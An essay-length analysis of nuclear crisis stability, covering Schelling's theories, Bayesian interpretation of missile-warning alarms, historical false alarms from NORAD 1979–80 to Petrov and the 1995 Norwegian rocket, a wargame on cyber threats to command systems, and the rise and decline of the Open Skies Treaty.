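Gavin argues that Schelling and his colleagues misunderstood surprise attack because they misread history. The attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the American fleet, but both governments already understood that war was very likely because the Roosevelt administration had demanded that Japan give up its gains in South-East Asia and its holdings in China. Most historians now think the First World War resulted from deliberate political choices, and not mainly from mobilisation schedules. Attacks unconnected to any political dispute are extremely rare.

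Gavin therefore considers political settlements more important than the design of weapons. The superpowers reached an understanding over Germany in 1963, when the United States still had a large nuclear advantage. Their relations worsened later in the 1970s, after they had signed treaties meant to stabilize the nuclear balance.

These examples are good evidence against the fear of an attack without a prior dispute, but weaker evidence against reciprocal fear, which arises once a dispute is under way. Japan went to war for political reasons, but the exposed ships at Pearl Harbor affected where it struck. Schelling was also less fixated on accidents than this criticism suggests. He argued that accidents do not cause war, writing "Decisions cause war" in a 1960 article that Air & Space Forces Magazine carried.

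Gavin also criticizes Schelling for wanting stability and coercion at the same time. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling argued that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy" rather than to win a battle. Gavin takes this to mean being ready to explode a nuclear weapon on Soviet territory as a demonstration. Around the same time, Schelling and Morton Halperin were writing a book on how arms control could reduce the risk of nuclear war. Paul Nitze later objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might answer with six and the Americans with twelve, until one side decided to take advantage of striking first.

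The two aims conflict because brinkmanship makes the other side think war is more likely, which raises its $p$. If its threshold is 50 per cent, raising $p$ from 5 per cent to 15 may frighten it into conceding without giving it a reason to strike. If its forces are so exposed that the threshold is 10 per cent, the same increase could start the war. Wilson's interpretation makes Schelling more consistent, because it treats a risky threat as a shock to a system stable enough to absorb it. That may fairly describe landing troops in Lebanon, but a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory would be a much larger shock, and Nitze's objection seems right.

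The United States also had a reason not to want complete stability. It had promised to defend West Germany, partly so that the Germans would not build their own bomb, and it expected to be outnumbered in a conventional war. Its threat to use nuclear weapons first was easier to believe if it had some hope of limiting Soviet retaliation. According to Gavin, this is one reason it kept buying counterforce weapons after the 1972 treaties. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly reduces the probability of conventional war.

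Schelling had considered a similar objection, that two invulnerable nuclear forces would cancel each other out and leave allies unprotected. He replied that secure forces would make a threat of *limited* nuclear retaliation more believable, because the other side would be less likely to mistake such retaliation for the start of an all-out attack. But this reply works only if the retaliation stays limited, which Nitze doubted.

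## Early warning, false alarms and doubtful command systems

A government considering striking first, or firing back before enemy warheads land, has to estimate the chance that an attack is under way. In peacetime it can spend months on this and consult spies, diplomats and inspectors. Once an alarm sounds, it has only minutes, and nearly all its information about the possible attack comes from satellites and radars.

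### From satellite to president

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American missile warning system after a run of false alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how the system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then detected the missile itself, within minutes if it came from a submarine and several minutes later if it came from the Soviet Union. Because the satellites detected heat and the radars detected solid objects, something that caused a false alarm in one would probably not cause one in the other.

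The readings went to four command posts. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, analysed them inside a mountain in Colorado. The other three posts were the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; a centre in the Pentagon; and that centre's backup in Maryland. The satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine missiles sent their data straight to all four. The remaining radars reported only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis.

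If something looked odd, duty officers at the four posts conferred. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a second conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and ordered the first steps to protect the forces. A third conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one when Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980.

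The time available to respond depends on where the missiles come from. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, a missile fired from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning. Radars in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes. One radar system of that decade gave three to seven minutes' warning of missiles fired from submarines off the American coast. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, believed Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

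A president has to decide quickly only if the plan is to launch missiles before the enemy can destroy them in their silos. A president willing to rely on submarines could wait for the explosions and be certain the attack was real. By the late 1970s American war plans included an option to launch under attack, which would start a war if the warning were false. The command-system specialist Bruce Blair thought this option had weakened the older safeguard of confirming an attack before responding.

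### What an alarm is worth

How much should an alarm change a leader's mind? The following figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm once in every 1,000 readings. Before the alarm, the chance that an attack is under way at any given reading is 1 in 100,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack once the alarm has sounded is

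$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.0098$$

or about 1 per cent. The sensor is very good, but attacks are so rare that nearly all its alarms are false. If it took one reading a day, it would give a false alarm roughly every three years, while a real attack would come about once in 270 years.

In a severe crisis the starting estimate, or *prior*, might be 1 in 100. The same alarm from the same sensor then means a 91 per cent chance of attack. Now add a second sensor, just as good as the first and independent of it:

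| | Calm (prior 1 in 100,000) | Crisis (prior 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor alone gives an alarm | 1% | 91% |
| First gives an alarm, second sees nothing | 0.01% | 9% |
| Both give an alarm | 91% | 99.99% |

Suppose the government strikes first when it thinks the probability of an attack is above one half, the threshold in the earlier game of waiting and striking. In calm times, an alarm from one sensor leaves the probability far below that threshold, and the second sensor's silence does not change the decision. In a crisis, the same alarm raises the probability far above the threshold, and only the second sensor's silence keeps the government from striking. Losing the second sensor would therefore be more dangerous in a crisis, when it would make a false alarm harder to recognise, than in calm times, when it would mainly make a real attack harder to recognise.

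The second sensor is not always enough. If leaders are frightened enough to put the prior chance of attack at 1 in 10, an alarm from one sensor and silence from the other still leave a 52 per cent chance of attack. Nobody can measure this prior, which is a judgement about the enemy's intentions, and it affects the result more than anything the engineers can do.

The calculation is also valid only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a shared computer that sets off both sensors at once. Two alarms in calm times would then mean about a 9 per cent chance of attack, instead of 91 per cent. The absence of an alarm is evidence against an attack only if the sensor would have detected one by then. A radar that cannot see over the horizon will not detect a missile during the first part of its flight.

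### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

By Hart and Goldwater's count, American duty officers conferred 147 times between January 1979 and June 1980, or roughly twice a week, about detections that might have been threats to North America. Four of the alarms escalated to a second conference. The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also reacted to other things that looked like one.

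The most frightening false alarm came on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown had written for Carter. A simulated attack had got into the live warning display. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected no missiles. Since critical warning data also travelled directly from the sensors to the other command posts, officers there noticed within a minute that something was wrong. According to Brown, they had dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes.

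The false alarm occurred when output from software being tested on NORAD's computers reached the live display in a way that nobody could later reproduce. The National Security Archive therefore calls it a distortion to blame a technician for loading the wrong training tape, as many accounts do.

Other accounts of that morning are less reassuring than Brown's. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president. Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces had raised their alert, whereas Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. A later collection from the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with a correct verdict in under six minutes. Brown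 had the records in front of him, but he was also preparing points to reassure Congress and the allies. In all the accounts, the sensors themselves had detected nothing.

The next failure came in May and June 1980. NORAD continuously sent the other posts a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a faulty chip worth 46 cents replaced some of the zeros with twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes three incidents. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2 missiles, then 200, and within two minutes bomber crews were on their way to start their engines. Six minutes after the first false display, it showed 2,020. The Pentagon's screens stayed blank for twelve minutes, then showed 200 missiles, and shortly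 afterwards 220 more that had supposedly already landed. Three days later, while NORAD was running the system in the same way to find the fault, the false warnings recurred.

Officers at all the command posts soon saw that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no attack, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. NORAD's own screens stayed normal because their data came by another route, and NORAD had no way of seeing what it was sending to everyone else. Engineers later gave it a display of its outgoing messages and changed the test message so that it no longer looked like a warning with the numbers left blank.

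Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, recalled Brzezinski's account of being telephoned at three in the morning during one of these alarms. Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, rang to report about 250 missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Brzezinski had not woken his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. The call is usually dated to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because that alarm began at 2.26 in the morning.

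Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, and the evidence supports them. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. He argued that if Soviet missile tests had been going on at the same time, or if relations had been worse, more nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done something more drastic. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that tensions were low in November 1979, so people had a low prior for an attack and doubted the warning from the start.

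Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore a real one, which Brown was determined to prevent. In the example above, a sensor that gave ten times as many false alarms would be much less useful, because an alarm in a crisis would then mean a 50 per cent chance of attack instead of 91 per cent. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, judged in 1981 that the corrections should prevent a repeat of these particular failures, but by 1985 it had found that NORAD's false reports had not stopped.

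The other two alarms had causes outside the computers. On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit for a missile launched off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980, Soviet forces test-fired four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area one of them might have been heading for included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A second sensor helps little in such a case, because the missiles are real and both sensors should detect them. The officers didn't know where the missiles were going, which the Soviet Union could have announced beforehand.

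Soviet leaders also lacked information. They learned that American forces had reacted to a nonexistent attack, and had to guess what those forces might do next time. Five days after the November alarm, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". When journalists asked in June 1980 whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond in kind, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

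### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. A satellite had reported a missile launch in the United States, and four more reports followed. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains what probably caused the false alarm. The satellite viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out of its sensors. But near the autumn equinox the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up, and high clouds over the base may have reflected sunlight into the sensors.

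The Soviet Union had brought the satellites into its command system only that year, to extend its warning from about 15 minutes to about 30. But for the first 15 minutes, radar could not check the satellites' warning because American missiles would still have been below the horizon. Petrov therefore had to rely on a single new sensor during a tense autumn. He reported the alarm as false, reasoning that nobody starts a war with just five missiles.

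This was sound Bayesian reasoning if his premise was right. Suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. The chance that a lone alarm is real, in the crisis column of the table, then falls from 91 per cent to 17 per cent. But the premise was a belief about American war plans that Petrov could not have checked, and an attacker might have fired a few missiles first to destroy Soviet command posts.

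Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war by himself. The Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, although the popular story assumes they would have launched on warning, as American forces might have. An alarm could have led Soviet leaders to issue a preliminary command that readied the missiles, but they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. People at three or more higher levels of command could also have spotted the mistake. Petrov's judgement is no less impressive, because he could not know what his superiors would do with a confirmed alarm. He believed that investigators later tried to blame him for the incident. The year after the incident, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle, effectively giving it a second independent sensor.

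### Able Archer 83

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that simulated a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. The danger, if there was one, came from how the Soviets interpreted real NATO activity, not from a machine failure as before.

How afraid Soviet leaders were is still disputed. According to History News Network, they feared that the exercise was the prelude to a first strike and prepared to pre-empt it. A 1984 American intelligence estimate recorded extra Soviet reconnaissance flights and heightened readiness among air units in East Germany and Poland, but concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board reviewed the episode and rejected this conclusion as too reassuring. More recently, the historian Simon Miles has argued that there was no war scare at the top of the Soviet government.

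The recorded behaviour fits both views, because a government puts aircraft on alert both when it expects an attack and when it thinks an attack very unlikely but is taking no chances. It seems well established that the Soviet Union took precautions, but not that it decided to strike first or came close to doing so.

Soviet officers could not be certain that the exercise was only an exercise, and NATO officers did not realise that anyone might doubt it. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American one in response. A matching alert would have been a normal precaution, but it would have looked to a worried Soviet officer like confirmation that NATO was preparing to attack. The 1990 review praised Perroots's decision but considered it lucky, because he had made it without knowing how frightened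 the Soviets might be.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews saw an object rising from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines might operate, and reported a possible missile. The alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin, but within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

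Norway had notified Russia and other countries of the launch weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. As with the Soviet test in March 1980, the sensors worked correctly, but their operators didn't know what the detected object was for. Getting the notice to the crews would have helped more than adding another radar.

Russia's warning system was also in poor condition in those years. Several radars were in countries that had left the Soviet Union, and most of the satellites were near the end of their working lives, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the system could detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect single launches.

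It is unclear how dangerous the episode was, and Yeltsin may have exaggerated it. Russia and the United States were on good terms, so a surprise attack would have seemed very unlikely to anyone who stopped to think. The same launch would have been more dangerous during a war scare if the letter had again been lost.

### Doubting one's own command system

In all these cases, the people in charge at least assumed that their own orders would get through. If a government thinks an enemy could cut it off from its nuclear weapons, many analysts expect it to use them while it still can.

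In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested this expectation with a wargame. Over two years, 580 players in 115 teams took part, each team acting as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear rival. In the first scenario, the rival stirs up an uprising in a border region and declares the region its own. In the second, it invades, readies its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the rival from launching its nuclear weapons, another learned that the rival had such a weapon against them, both applied to the third, and neither applied to the fourth.

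| The team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Had a cyber weapon and was vulnerable to one | 38% | 11% |
| Had a cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Was vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Nobody used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, the teams that had only a vulnerability were the least likely to go on alert, and none of them struck first. No team cited fear for its own command system in its written plan as a reason to use nuclear weapons, and many players thought their vulnerability had made them more restrained. Schneider and colleagues concluded that such fear created no immediate incentive to pre-empt.

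The danger in the second scenario came from players' confidence. Of the teams that had only a cyber weapon, 82 per cent used it, as did 92 per cent of those that were also vulnerable. More than 30 per cent of the teams without one still planned to attack the enemy's command system. Both handouts had described the weapon in almost the same uncertain terms, but players tended to trust their own and play down the enemy's. Many combined a cyber attack with air strikes or special forces raids on the enemy's nuclear weapons. They did so because they thought they had found a way to win, not because they feared being struck.

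The vulnerable teams' restraint is only partly reassuring. One player explained that "we didn't think we'd be able to" launch, and another doubted whether the team's deterrent was real. A state that holds back because it thinks its weapons won't work is not going to pre-empt, but this doubt can weaken deterrence if an enemy shares it, because the enemy then has less reason to fear retaliation.

Some vulnerable teams also tried to make their retaliation certain by giving launch authority to junior commanders or to machines. One team told its commanders to retaliate for either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, a failure like NORAD's in June 1980 might start a nuclear war if a commander mistook it for sabotage. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, in the 1980s. It was meant to let a few officers in a deep bunker send launch orders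 if nuclear weapons had exploded and they had lost contact with the leadership. Such a system can improve crisis stability by reassuring leaders that they can safely wait, but it also leaves the final decision to a few people who know almost nothing about what is happening outside.

Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications), is more worried about vulnerable command systems. Press argues that a state which fears for its arsenal will raise its alert level, disperse its weapons and delegate authority to fire them, and that an enemy may read these steps as preparations for an attack and so strike first. Command systems are tempting targets because they have few critical sites. Even the United States probably has only a few dozen, compared with hundreds of targets among its missiles, bombers and submarines. American forces also tend to open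 a conventional war by attacking the enemy's communications and leaders, and some states use the same networks for conventional and nuclear forces. Press thinks the problem is worst for Pakistan, North Korea and Russia, because they plan to use nuclear weapons in a controlled way against a stronger conventional army, which requires a much better command system than a single act of revenge.

The wargame does not refute this. Some of the delegation that Press predicts did occur, and the game could not show how an enemy would react because the teams had no live opponent. The two states in the game were also evenly matched, while Press is mainly concerned with weak states facing strong ones.

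The game had other limits. Teams of four to six people spent about three hours on it, and only 16 per cent of players said they had nuclear expertise. They learned that an enemy *could* disable their command system, but never experienced that failure during the game. The cyber weapon was deliberately made far more powerful than any likely to exist, so that a finding of no effect would be convincing. This strengthens evidence of restraint but makes the overconfidence harder to interpret, since players had been told that the weapon would probably work.

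The samples are also small. If the four groups were about equal, each had around 29 teams, so the gap between 28 and 38 per cent is about three teams. Finding no nuclear use in 29 teams is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 per cent. The result is good evidence that fear does not drive most groups to pre-empt, but it does not rule out rare exceptions, and a single one in a real crisis would be enough to start a nuclear war.

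### When the data may be forged

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the effect of a cyberattack depends on how the victim has built its network. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but an attacker who can disable a hub may be confident enough to strike deliberately. If conventional forces use the same hubs, an enemy fighting a conventional war may accidentally damage the nuclear system, and the victim may mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. Many small, overlapping links are harder to destroy, but when nuclear and conventional systems share them, the complexity makes accidents more likely. The safest design is a separate nuclear network with many paths, but it is also the slowest and most expensive. Schneider draws these hypotheses from network theory and does not test them.

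American warning networks now use many sensors, so hacking one would achieve little. But algorithms combine the sensors' data in a few processing centres. Schneider thinks the most dangerous attack would leave these centres running and alter what they report. Even small changes might make operators distrust everything on their screens. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) raises the related concern that people who don't know how an AI system reached its assessment cannot be certain it is right.

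The invented figures show how much damage such distrust could do. In a crisis, one alarm and one silent sensor meant a 9 per cent chance of attack. If the operators think there is a one-in-five chance that an enemy has rigged the second sensor to show nothing, its silence is much weaker evidence against an attack, and the chance of attack rises to 68 per cent. The operators' suspicion is enough to cause this rise, even if the enemy never touched the sensor.

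Schneider finds some comfort in the record, which suggests that people are very cautious about nuclear alarms. But the American officers of 1979 and 1980 could be cautious because they trusted the satellites and radars that showed no attack. Those alarms don't show what the officers would have done without that trust.

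## The Open Skies Treaty and what its loss removed

A leader who hears an alarm already has an opinion about how likely an attack is, and that opinion can matter more than the alarm. Governments form these opinions over months by watching each other's bases, depots and exercises. The Open Skies Treaty let its members do some of this from aircraft, with officers of the observed country on board. A flight took at least three days to arrange, so it could make leaders more or less afraid of an attack before a radar reading came, but it could not help them judge the reading itself.

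### The offer Moscow refused

At the 1955 Geneva summit, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. He said this would guard "against the possibility of a great surprise attack", according to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's *20 years of Open Skies*. The Soviet Union refused. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) explains that Soviet leaders regarded overflights as espionage and thought the United States had more to gain from them.

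They were probably right that the United States would gain more. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) writes in *Cold War in Space* that Soviet spies got into American institutions without much trouble, whereas the KGB caught most of the agents the United States sent to the Soviet Union. The newest American maps of some Soviet regions dated from tsarist times.

A state is worse off letting inspectors in if its rival overestimates its strength, and Washington badly overestimated the Soviet Union's. In 1956 the US Air Force believed that Moscow had about 100 M-4 long-range bombers. When U-2 spy planes photographed the main Soviet strategic airfields, analysts found no M-4s.

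Eisenhower now had good evidence but could not use it in public. The flights violated Soviet airspace, so he kept them secret even from Congress. Members of Congress doubted figures that came without a source and kept the defence budget high. A Soviet missile brought down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, and Eisenhower never approved another flight over the Soviet Union.

### Corona and the missile gap

By then Americans were more worried about missiles than bombers. In February 1960 a CIA memorandum estimated that the Soviet Union might have 140 to 200 missiles able to reach the United States as early as 1961. This was the "missile gap" that featured in that year's presidential election.

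Photographs from the first American spy satellites, code-named Corona, showed that there was no missile gap. The satellites dropped their film in capsules, which aircraft caught by their parachutes. The first twelve launches failed. Film of the Soviet Union first came back in August 1960, and after studying Corona's pictures the CIA cut its estimate of Soviet missiles for 1961 to between 10 and 25. In 1964 it estimated that the Soviet Union had at most 197, when the United States had more than 800. Lyndon Johnson said that space photography alone was worth ten times the cost of the space programme, "because tonight we know how many missiles the enemy has".

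Muszyński-Sulima argues that Corona also ended serious talk in Washington of a preventive war, which the bomber commander Curtis LeMay had favoured. An accurate count removes one motive for such a war, the fear of falling behind. But it cannot fully explain American restraint, because the same photographs showed that the Soviet Union was weak, and a weak enemy is a more tempting target. The evidence also comes almost entirely from American records. Most Soviet archives on the subject are still closed, so we know much less about how satellites affected Moscow.

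Corona's role in the Cuban missile crisis is better evidence that photographs can calm a government. Clouds hid Cuba from a satellite launched to photograph it, but pictures of eastern Europe showed that the Soviet Union's allies were making only minor military preparations. Kennedy's advisers concluded that Moscow was not preparing for a major war. In the game of waiting and striking, the photographs lowered $p$, the probability the United States assigned to an attack.

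No treaty authorised any of this. The Soviet Union in effect conceded that satellites could fly over any country when it sent Sputnik, the first satellite, over the United States without permission in 1957. Within a few years the superpowers had much of what Eisenhower had proposed, but the other countries of Europe still could not observe their neighbours this way.

### How a flight worked

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in 1989 and, at Canada's suggestion, extended it to all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. They signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It came into force on 1 January 2002 and had 34 members by 2020. According to the OSCE's *Open Skies*, its stated purpose was to promote openness and to help check compliance with other agreements, such as the treaty limiting tanks and artillery in Europe. The Open Skies Treaty did not itself limit any weapons.

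A mission followed a fixed timetable:

- The observing state gave at least 72 hours' notice, which the host had to acknowledge within 24 hours.
- At least a day before take-off it presented a flight plan, which could cover any point in the host's territory. The host could propose changes for safety or bad weather but could not put any area off limits.
- Officers from both countries flew together, usually in the observing state's aircraft.
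- The visitors had to finish within 96 hours of arriving.
- The host received a copy of all the images, and any other member could buy them.

The treaty allowed ordinary cameras, video, infrared scanners and radar, but members had to certify each sensor before using it. The sharpest images had a resolution of 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to study the electronics on top of either. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that customers can buy satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres. But an aircraft can fly below clouds that would block a satellite's ordinary camera.

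Each member had to accept a yearly quota of flights based on its size and importance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Treaty on Open Skies* lists quotas of 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 for countries such as Germany and Ukraine. Even if the other members had used their full allowance, they would have flown over Russia or Belarus only about once every nine days, and each flight would have covered a small part of the two countries' territory.

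Members had made about 1,500 flights by October 2019. The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States.

### Two withdrawals

President Trump announced on 21 May 2020 that the United States would withdraw from the treaty. "Until they adhere we will pull out," he said of the Russians, according to Shephard Media's *US pulls out of Treaty on Open Skies*. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November.

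Russia began its own withdrawal in January 2021. The reason given in the Russian parliament's bill was that America's allies could still pass images of Russia to Washington, while Russia could no longer fly over America. As a candidate, Joe Biden had criticised Trump's decision to withdraw, but in May 2021 his administration told Moscow that it would not rejoin, citing Russia's continued violations. Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*), and Russia's membership ended that December. The US Air Force had already retired both of its Open Skies aircraft.

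The treaty still exists. OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 members, whose representatives meet every month in Vienna and review the distribution of flights every year. The German foreign ministry's disarmament report still has a table for Open Skies activities in 2025. But 28 of the 32 members now belong to NATO, so the remaining flights are mostly by allies over allies. The main exception is Belarus, which is still a member although Russian troops invaded Ukraine from its territory in 2022.

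European governments have offered Moscow talks on returning to the treaty's mechanisms and on limiting where each side puts certain missiles, according to *FT* (2026), the Belarusian news site Charter 97's summary of a Financial Times report.

### Russia's restrictions

The American complaints about Russia were mostly justified. In 2014 Russia set a 500-kilometre limit on flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania. In September 2019 it refused to let an American and Canadian crew fly over a large military exercise.

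Since 2010 Russia had also refused flights along its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which most of the world regards as part of Georgia. The treaty banned flights within ten kilometres of a non-member's border, and Russia argued that the ban applied because it had recognised the two regions as independent countries. Other members could hardly accept this argument without appearing to recognise them too. *Turbulence in arms control* (Lavikainen, 2020) describes a similar tactic in Crimea, where Russia designated a refuelling airfield after annexing the peninsula. Any Western crew that landed there might have seemed to accept the annexation.

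Thomas Countryman, a former State Department official who opposed withdrawal, argues in the Arms Control Association's *Trump's Withdrawal From the Open Skies Treaty Is Reckless and Self-Defeating* (2020) that these restrictions covered less than 1 per cent of Russian territory. That figure is a poor measure of the harm, because a state that can close the places it most wants to hide gives up little by opening the rest. Kaliningrad, for example, is less than a thousandth of Russia's area, but Poland and Lithuania have more reason to watch it than almost anywhere else.

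Countryman's case is stronger on whether diplomacy could have removed the restrictions. In February 2020 Russia allowed American, Estonian and Lithuanian observers to exceed the limit over Kaliningrad, and by March it had promised not to refuse flights over exercises again, according to Good Authority. The American ambassador was still dissatisfied and the Georgian dispute remained, but this was progress, and it came less than three months before Trump announced the withdrawal.

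Kaliningrad is also small enough to watch from outside. In October 2026 an American reconnaissance aircraft circled the region for more than three hours, according to *US Spy Aircraft Circles Around Kaliningrad Region for Over 3 Hours* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik based on flight data. The United States does not need a treaty for such flights, but they carry no Russians on board, and an approaching spy plane is more likely to cause alarm than an invited one. Aircraft outside Russian airspace also cannot observe much of the Russian interior.

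### Mapping America

The Trump administration also accused Russia of using its flights to map civilian infrastructure for a possible attack. Flights could help with that, but the treaty did not bar members from photographing industrial plants, airports, roads and railways. Canfil (2020), in *The U.S. Will Exit the Open Skies Treaty and It's Unclear Why*, adds that the administration gave few details and seems never to have raised the matter in the treaty's own commission.

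The United States argued that satellites take better pictures than the treaty's aircraft, and also that the flights gave Russia a dangerous advantage. Canfil and Countryman both see a contradiction here, but the two complaints are compatible if Russian satellites are worse than American ones. Moscow could then benefit from images that would give Washington nothing new, as some American military and intelligence officials feared when Russia fitted digital cameras.

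Russia had other ways to get similar pictures, including buying sharper ones from satellite companies, which weakens the complaint. In 2016 the admiral in charge of the US Navy's submarine missiles judged that Open Skies images had "only incremental value" for Russia. *The Open Skies Treaty and Prospects for European Confidence-Building Measures*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, also casts doubt on whether the flights put the United States or its allies at greater risk.

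RUSI is more sympathetic to the argument that the treaty had become obsolete. The two American aircraft dated from 1961, still used wet film and often broke down. If the United States had stayed in the treaty, it would have had to buy new ones, and in 2018 a House committee blocked the Air Force's plan to do so.

Supporters of leaving the treaty also hoped to gain leverage. The Daily Signal predicted that Russia would see that the United States was willing to leave New START too, and would help bring China into a new agreement. Instead, Russia left Open Skies, and the two governments extended New START in 2021 without China.

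### Photographs that everyone could see

The best argument for the treaty is that its members could show photographs from its flights to anyone. A government that publishes a spy satellite photograph may reveal how good the satellite is, and it can expect the accused country to call the photograph a fake. An Open Skies photograph came from a certified camera. The accused country's officers were on the plane when the crew took it, and their government had its own copy.

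Open Skies members made 22 flights over Russia during the first phase of the war in Ukraine, which began in 2014, and could share the images freely, according to Lavikainen. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, called the imagery "a key visual aid" in talks with allies and with Russia about that crisis. Images he could share would have helped Eisenhower in 1957, when Congress would not believe what the U-2 had found.

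The flights also gave countries without spy satellites information that did not depend on Washington. The former secretary of state George Shultz called Open Skies these countries' "only means" of easing security concerns with timely pictures from above. Two researchers in Hamburg, quoted in The Moscow Times (2021), warned that most of America's European allies had no reconnaissance satellites of their own. An ally that cannot check a warning must trust it or ignore it, and allies that disagree about whether an attack is coming will struggle to deter it together.

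Shultz's remark is less true now than when he made it. In April 1986, while Moscow was playing down the accident at Chernobyl, television stations broadcast pictures of the reactor from a French commercial satellite and an American civilian one. By 2018, 38 countries had reconnaissance or remote-sensing satellites, and the number of these satellites not owned by the United States had tripled in a decade to about 300 (Robert S. Wilson, 2021). In *Private Eyes in the Sky*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) argue that private owners of satellite images can now check governments' claims and publish the images even if governments object.

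Commercial images replace much of what the treaty gave a country like Estonia, and they can be taken without giving the photographed state three days' warning. They do not replace the joint procedure, because a company can refuse a customer or sell to someone else first, and the photographed state has not agreed that the image is genuine.

Another argument for the treaty is that regular contact lowers suspicion. Officers who had trained to fight each other shared a cabin, checked each other's equipment and signed a joint report. This seems plausible, but the evidence is mostly testimony from people who took part in the treaty. The treaty also gave its members new things to quarrel about. In 2017 the United States limited Russian flights over Alaska and Hawaii in response to Russia's limit on flights over Kaliningrad, and stopped Russian crews from staying overnight at two of its bases. Russia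 then closed three of its own bases to American flights. In 2018 there were no routine flights anywhere, because Georgia would not approve any flight quotas that let Russia fly over its territory, as BITS (2018), a Berlin research centre, explains. Lavikainen concludes that Russia and the United States had used the treaty to erode the trust it was meant to build.

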